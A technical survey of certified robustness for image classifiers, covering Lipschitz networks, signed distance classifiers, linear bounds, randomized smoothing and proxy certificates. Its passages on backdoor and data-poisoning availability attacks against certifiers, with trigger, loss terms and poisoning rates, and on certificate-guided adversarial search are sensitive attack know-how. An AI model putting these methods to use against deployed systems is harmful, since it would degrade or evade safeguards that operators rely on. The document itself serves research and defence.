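Any system that flags uncertain predictions needs a fallback, and attackers can exploit this. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that compute a certificate for each prediction and abstain when they can't. The attacks make certification fail so that the system must use its fallback. They don't try to produce a wrong prediction or a false certificate.

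If the model takes time c per input, the fallback takes time F, and the system abstains on a share a of inputs, the average time per input is c + aF. Suppose the model takes 5 ms and the fallback is a person who needs 5 seconds. With abstentions on 6% of inputs, the average is about 0.3 seconds. If an attacker makes the system abstain every time, the average rises to about 5 seconds, and the person has about 17 times as much work. If the fallback is a weaker model instead of a person, the attack makes the answers worse rather than slowing them down.

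The attack plants a backdoor during training. The network behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, here a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner. Lorenz and colleagues built the backdoor in two ways.

In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim. The certifier computes a guaranteed range for each logit and certifies a prediction if the predicted class's range lies entirely above every other class's range. The attacker adds a term to the training loss that makes these ranges overlap whenever the trigger is present. Other terms preserve accuracy and certificates on normal images, so the victim sees nothing unusual in testing.

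In the indirect attack, the attacker only adds images to the victim's training data, all with the trigger and random labels. The network can't learn a consistent answer for them, so its margins on images with the trigger become small and certification fails.

The table shows the share of predictions that the certifier could still guarantee on attacked networks. The radii are ℓ∞ distances, and "provable training" means training that directly optimises the certifier's bounds. The indirect attacks used one poisoned image for every 100 normal ones.

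| Dataset, attack and training | Radius | Normal images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, indirect, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| MNIST, indirect, provable training | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| MNIST, indirect, provable training | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, indirect, ordinary training | 0.005 | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Traffic signs, indirect, provable training | 0.005 | 82.2% | 40.8% |

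The direct attack was the most effective. At a radius of 0.05, it reduced certified predictions by 95 percentage points compared with an unattacked network, although the attacked network still classified 98.6% of the triggered images correctly. The paper's abstract attributes this fall to poisoning 1% of the training data, but it comes from the direct attack, in which the attacker controls training.

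Poisoning the data also worked well in most cases. In a separate test with ordinary training on MNIST, poisoning 0.5% of the images cut the share of predictions certified at a radius of 0.02 from 88.3% to 8.9%, and poisoning 1% cut it to 3.5%. The effect was similar with a different certifier.

In the fourth row, which is the exception, the certifier still guaranteed 93.6% of the predictions on triggered images. But networks with provable training classified only 8.8% of such images correctly on average across the five radii tested. The system would therefore have acted on stable but mostly wrong predictions instead of using the fallback.

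A system may abstain often even when it is not under attack. On the traffic signs, the certifier could guarantee only 46.7% of an ordinarily trained network's predictions at a radius of 0.005, which is slightly more than one grey level. For a larger network with six convolutional layers, trained on adversarial examples, it could guarantee none of the predictions at a radius of 0.01.

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors, with little success. Two look for signs that the trigger pushes images towards a particular class, but this backdoor has no target class. The third removes neurons that are rarely active on normal images. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% of normal images.

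Lorenz and colleagues didn't test Counter-Attack, but it has the same weakness, and an attacker wouldn't need a backdoor to exploit it. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the input is 0.8 from the boundary, as in the earlier example. Fooling the system requires a perturbation larger than 1.3, but moving the input 0.3 towards the boundary is enough to get it flagged. Raising ε to 0.7 would increase the perturbation needed to fool the system to 1.5, but reduce the one needed to trigger a flag to 0.1. Lorenz and colleagues advise designing the fallback to handle the system's full load, but a car's driver or a small team of reviewers may not be able to do that.

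## Models that report a safe radius in one pass

An attack needs many passes because an ordinary prediction doesn't show how quickly the margin can shrink as the input changes. If designers limit that rate when they build the network, one forward pass gives both a prediction and a radius within which the prediction can't change. In 2026, the best network of this kind correctly classified and certified 41% of ImageNet test images, but only against very small perturbations. It was also less accurate than ordinary networks. Other methods can certify existing models, but they need more computation or give a weaker guarantee.

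### From a margin to a radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a network's logit vector F(x) is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ to the input changes it by at most L‖δ‖.

To change the prediction, δ has to close the gap between the largest logit and some other logit. Suppose it lowers the largest by a and raises the other by b. Then a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖². For a given a² + b², the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, so a + b ≤ √2·L‖δ‖. If the margin is M, the prediction can't change while ‖δ‖ is less than

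M / (√2·L).

The digit classifier in the first section predicted "3" with a margin of 1.5. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, the certified radius is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. If L is 10, the same logits give a radius of only 0.106. L is fixed for a given network, so certifying each new prediction takes one forward pass and a division.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues, also gives the rule for other norms. The divisor is 2L if L limits changes in the ℓ∞ norm, and L if it limits changes in the ℓ1 norm.

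### Why ordinary networks get tiny radii

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. The simplest upper bound on it is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer in the ℓ2 norm, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

This product can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100.

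*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* tested such products on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. With two layers, the average ℓ∞ certificate was 0.0026, while an attack found adversarial examples at a distance of 0.129. With three layers, the certificate fell to 0.00007, about a fiftieth of a grey level, while the attack found examples at 0.148.

A better estimate of L wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary networks really are steep. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a ResNet-56 classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, and a perturbation of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. The margin falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, roughly 100 times the fastest rate possible in a 1-Lipschitz network. No valid certificate for the ResNet on this image could exceed about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified the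 same image to 0.24.

### Building and training 1-Lipschitz networks

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network. Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. This avoids the problem in the example above, where the product was misleading because layers stretched some directions and shrank others.

Ordinary training steps would soon make the matrices lose this property. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes three remedies:

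- Add a penalty to the training loss for matrices that aren't orthogonal. The result is only close to orthogonal, so the constant isn't strictly guaranteed.
- Train unrestricted parameters and convert them into an orthogonal matrix with a formula. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix, it gives a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal parameters.
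- Change the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

With the second method, a program can usually compute the final matrices once and store them, so a prediction takes no more computation than in an ordinary network of the same size. Some versions for convolutional layers require extra computation for every input.

The choice of activation function also matters. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but its output is constant for negative inputs. Taking absolute values or sorting the values in pairs preserves lengths. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

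A 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy can have margins close to zero, so its certificates can be small even though its Lipschitz constant is known. Developers therefore choose a target radius ε and use a training loss that pushes the correct class's logit at least √2·ε above the others.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used the third training method to build 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. These are the networks' best results at the usual ℓ2 radii. The two CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images.

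| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

These radii are small. A radius of 0.14 covers a change of 36 grey levels in one colour value, or about two-thirds of a grey level in each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values if the change is spread evenly.

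Hu and colleagues don't compare their networks with unconstrained ones. Unconstrained networks reach more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the constraint lowers accuracy there by a few percentage points. The loss is much larger on ImageNet, where an unconstrained ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of the images correctly with one-eightieth as many parameters as the largest LipNeXt.

Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy further. When the team trained a separate ImageNet network for a radius of 1, its accuracy was 41.0% and its certified accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% certified by an earlier 1-Lipschitz network at that radius. The improvement over earlier work was slight at a radius of 0.14, where BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated training images, had already certified 40.7%.

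Bigger networks gave better results in the team's ImageNet tests, so these figures will probably rise. More data also helps, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### When the margin equals the distance

A Lipschitz certificate is only a lower bound on d(x), and it can be loose. Brau and colleagues (2023) aimed to build a network whose margin equals d(x). They call such a network a signed distance classifier. The difference between any two of its logits is the distance to the boundary between those two classes, positive on one side and negative on the other.

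Suppose a circle of radius 1 around the origin separates two classes. The scores f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 and g(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 make the same predictions. At the point (1.2, 1.6), which is 1 away from the circle, f is 1 and g is 3, so only f gives the distance. The gradient of f at that point is (0.6, 0.8). Moving a distance of 1 against the gradient leads to (0.6, 0.8), the closest point on the circle. A signed distance classifier therefore gives the distance in one forward pass and the closest adversarial example with an additional backward pass.

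The gradient of f has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, where f has a sharp point. Brau and colleagues prove that if a smooth score has a gradient of length 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance to the boundary in some zone around it.

The theorem can't be extended to the whole input space, because the only smooth functions with a unit gradient everywhere are affine (of the form w·x + b). In two dimensions, the argument starts from the fact that any path following a unit gradient is a straight line. Two such lines can't cross, because the gradient would need two directions at the crossing. All the lines are therefore parallel, so the function is affine.

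A smooth network that satisfied the condition everywhere would therefore be a linear classifier, which is too simple for most image problems. The practical version, the unitary-gradient network, satisfies it almost everywhere. The exceptions are the kinks where its activation functions switch.

The margin may be smaller than the distance because of the kinks. The function f(x) = 2 − ||x| − 1| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kinks. At x = 0 it equals 1, but the nearest point where it reaches zero is 3 away. The certified radius of 1 is still valid, because a score of 1 can't fall to zero within a shorter distance if the slope is never steeper than 1. But it is only a third of the true distance.

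To keep the gradient's length at 1, every layer before the last must preserve the length of a gradient passing back through it. Such a layer can't have more outputs than inputs, whereas ordinary image networks add channels as they go deeper. Brau and colleagues add channels by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which only rearranges the values. In the last layer, the weight vectors of any two classes must differ by a vector of length 1. One solution is to make the weight vectors perpendicular, each with length 1/√2. The difference between any two logits is then 1-Lipschitz, so the certificate is the margin itself, without the division by √2.

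### The CIFAR-10 results

Brau and colleagues compared their network with three other 1-Lipschitz designs. For each correctly classified image, they divided the certificate by the distance that a slow minimum-norm attack found. They did this for one set of networks with normalised inputs, where the attack could choose any pixel values, and another with raw pixels, where the attack had to keep the values in range.

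| Network | Certificate as a share of distance, no pixel limits | Accuracy, normalised | Certificate as a share of distance, with pixel limits | Accuracy, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary-gradient | 0.96 | 71.9–72.7% | 0.70–0.71 | 70.4–70.6% |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 78.0% | 0.58 | 68.8% |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 79.0% | 0.46 | 72.2% |
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 78.7% | 0.34 | 66.4% |

The division by √2 explains only part of the difference. Without it, LipConvNet5's 0.52 would rise to about 0.74, still well below 0.96. The rest probably arises because the other networks' margins often fall more slowly than the Lipschitz limit allows.

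The 2023 paper rejects minimum-norm attacks as too slow for online use, but it relies on them for this measurement. It uses the iterative penalty method for distances without pixel limits and DDN for distances with them. The true distance lies between the certificate and the attack's result. Their ratio averages 0.96, so each is off by at most about 4% on average.

With pixel limits, some gap is unavoidable, because the certificate also allows for points that aren't valid images.

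The unitary-gradient network was 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the other designs on normalised inputs, but about as accurate on raw pixels. Enlarging the images from 32 to 256 pixels per side raised its accuracy to 78.5%, because its later layers had more spatial detail. In that setting, it also had the highest certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.5.

But those radii apply to the enlarged image. If each original pixel becomes an 8-by-8 block, enlarging the image multiplies the ℓ2 norm of any change by eight, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about 0.06 to the original.

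### Linear bounds for an existing network

Retraining isn't always possible. Fast-Lin, the main algorithm in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, certifies a ReLU network as it stands. Like MIPVerify, it first works out limits l and u on each ReLU's input z within the radius. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU's output lies between two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

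Fast-Lin replaces each undecided ReLU with these lines, layer by layer, until it has a linear lower bound on the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other logit. A formula gives the smallest value of that bound within the radius. If this value is positive for every other class, no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. A binary search finds the largest radius that passes this test.

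The lines lose information about how ReLUs vary together. Suppose a margin equals 0.4 plus one ReLU minus an identical ReLU, and their shared input z ranges from −1 to 1. The true margin is always 0.4. But the lower line for the first ReLU is 0.5z and the upper line for the second is 0.5z + 0.5, so the calculated bound is −0.1 and certification fails.

On tiny networks with 20 neurons per layer, the average ℓ∞ certificate was 0.031 when the exact minimum was 0.078, and 0.023 when it was 0.068. On larger MNIST networks, the gap to the best attack grew with depth:

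| Layers of 1,024 neurons | Fast-Lin certificate | Attack's distance | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.148 | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.130 | 2.3 s |

CROWN, also from 2018, improves on this by fitting the lower line to each ReLU separately. Newer tools adjust the lines by optimisation or split undecided ReLUs into cases. The guarantee remains absolute, but tighter bounds usually take more computation.

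### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common class and p₂ that of the next, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

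This is another Lipschitz certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that averaging over the noise keeps Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability from changing faster than 1/σ, however steep the original network is. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's prediction on the clean image.

The method needs a lot of computation because the program estimates the probabilities by sampling. If all 1,950 noisy copies agree, σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.35 at 99.9% confidence. If all 10,000 agree, the radius rises only to 1.60. At the 5 ms per pass assumed for the camera, 2,000 passes run one after another would take 10 seconds. The copies are independent, so many processors can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

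There is also a small chance, typically set at 0.1%, that the samples are unrepresentative and the certificate is wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses, but a certificate still gives much stronger assurance than a failed attack. The error comes only from the noise, so an attacker can't make it more likely by choosing a difficult input, provided the noise is fresh each time.

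*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading certified methods for ℓ2 perturbations. Smoothing requires a classifier that stays accurate on noisy images, so developers often retrain the network on such images or put a denoising model in front of it.

### Proxy certificates

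*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, replaces most of the sampling with a test that runs the network on one noisy copy of the image. Before deployment, the method runs randomized smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It then sets a threshold for the network's score on the noisy copy, so that few images that lack a smoothing certificate score above it. In use, the system approves a prediction if the score exceeds the threshold.

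The guarantee holds on average over the choice of calibration images, the clean input and the noise. If an attacker moves a clean input from the same distribution as the calibration images anywhere within the radius r, the probability that the attack changes the prediction and the test still approves it is at most 5%.

The guarantee therefore does not bound the error rate for a particular input. The rate may be above 5% for one class, or for one unlucky set of calibration images, and the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of clean inputs changes. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approvals. If the test approves 29% of inputs, as it did at a radius of 0.5, the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be wrong.

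The permitted error on the calibration images must be below 5% to allow for the attacker's perturbation. With σ = 0.5, the method's formula lowers it to 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and to less than 0.1% at 0.75. Even 500 calibration images are too few to establish a rate that low, so the standard version certified nothing at 0.75, but a version with much more sampling during calibration did reach that radius.

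The table compares results on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Correct and certified or approved | Passes per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | 1 | Every certificate holds |
| Randomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 2,000 | Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error |
| Proxy certificate, ResNet-50 | 48.5% | 51 | Wrong approvals average at most 5% of inputs |

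The proxy's approval test takes one pass, and the other 50 produce the majority vote. A faster version uses the same noisy pass for the label and the approval. The system can also run the full smoothing certificate whenever the approval test rejects an input, which takes 829 passes on average. Pass counts for different networks aren't directly comparable, since one pass through a LipNeXt with 80 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50 may take as much compute as dozens through the ResNet-50.

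The paper recommends the method for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing datasets or deciding when to run a check that needs more computation. Like Marro and Lombardi's corrected attack distances, it is inadequate for online certification as defined here, because nobody can tell which approvals are wrong.

### Rounding errors and other gaps in the guarantee

The Lipschitz proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives counterexamples to certificates from a program that had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. An attacker who chooses the network's weights can even make the program wrongly certify normal test images at commonly used radii. Murray's remedy is to calculate separately how far rounding can move the outputs and allow for it in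 the certificate.

Software can also get L wrong. The usual iterative method for finding the most a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Other methods approach it from above and avoid this error.

Even a correct certificate covers only changes that are small in its norm. Shifting a 32-by-32 image of a fine chequerboard by one pixel can flip every value between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 change of about 55. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers can get around a certificate by using rotations, shifts or another norm. They also point out that a system can certify an input that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class. In their view, the only reliable information a system can act on is the absence of a certificate.

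This goes too far for sensor noise with a known limit. If the disturbance is smaller than the certified radius, it can't have changed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and they accept that partial protection may be better than none. They mainly worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other safeguards.

Certificates can cover other kinds of change if researchers choose a suitable measure of distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a text classifier that certifies, in one forward pass, how many edits can be made to its input without changing the prediction.

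### Using a certificate to find a closer adversarial example

A published radius can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage attack that uses certificates. If the system reports a radius of 0.3 for the original image, no image within that distance can be adversarial, so the attack makes its first step slightly longer than 0.3. It chooses later steps in the same way.

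Once the attack has crossed the boundary, it uses the adversarial example's certified radius to move the example closer to the original. Suppose the example is 1.2 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.4. The model assigns the same wrong class to every point within 0.4 of the example, so the attack can move it almost 0.4 straight back towards the original, to a distance of about 0.8.

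The table gives median ℓ2 distances for successful attacks against networks with randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5. The percentages are success rates.

| Dataset | Certification-aware attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.02 (90%) | 2.17 (91%) | 5.46 (93%) | 14.43 (9%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 (91%) | 0.92 (92%) | 3.13 (98%) | 2.44 (88%) |
| ImageNet | 1.14 (63%) | 2.05 (82%) | 33.22 (53%) | 2.89 (56%) |

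On CIFAR-10, the new attack's median perturbation was 10% smaller than PGD's. The new attack found the closest adversarial example for 87% of the images and took 0.5 seconds per image instead of 2.2. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because the attack failed on 37% of the images, which may have been the most robust ones. The comparison also omits DDN, FMN and ALMA, so a stronger ordinary attack might narrow the gap.

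These attacks don't break any certificate because, as Cullen and colleagues say, every adversarial example the attacks find lies outside the certified radius of the original image. If the largest expected perturbation is smaller than that radius, the prediction is as safe as before. The attacks endanger systems that face larger perturbations and rely on someone noticing them.

The team recommends publishing only the predicted class. Hiding the radius alone isn't enough, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from the class probabilities, and the attack still worked well with an estimated σ. An attacker could still train a copy of the model and certify the copy, but this would take more effort. The team left testing the defence to future work.

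A system that certifies its own predictions can keep the radius private, because it only has to compare the radius with ε. If outsiders can see which inputs the system flags, they still learn whether each radius exceeds ε, and some attackers may want to trigger the flag.
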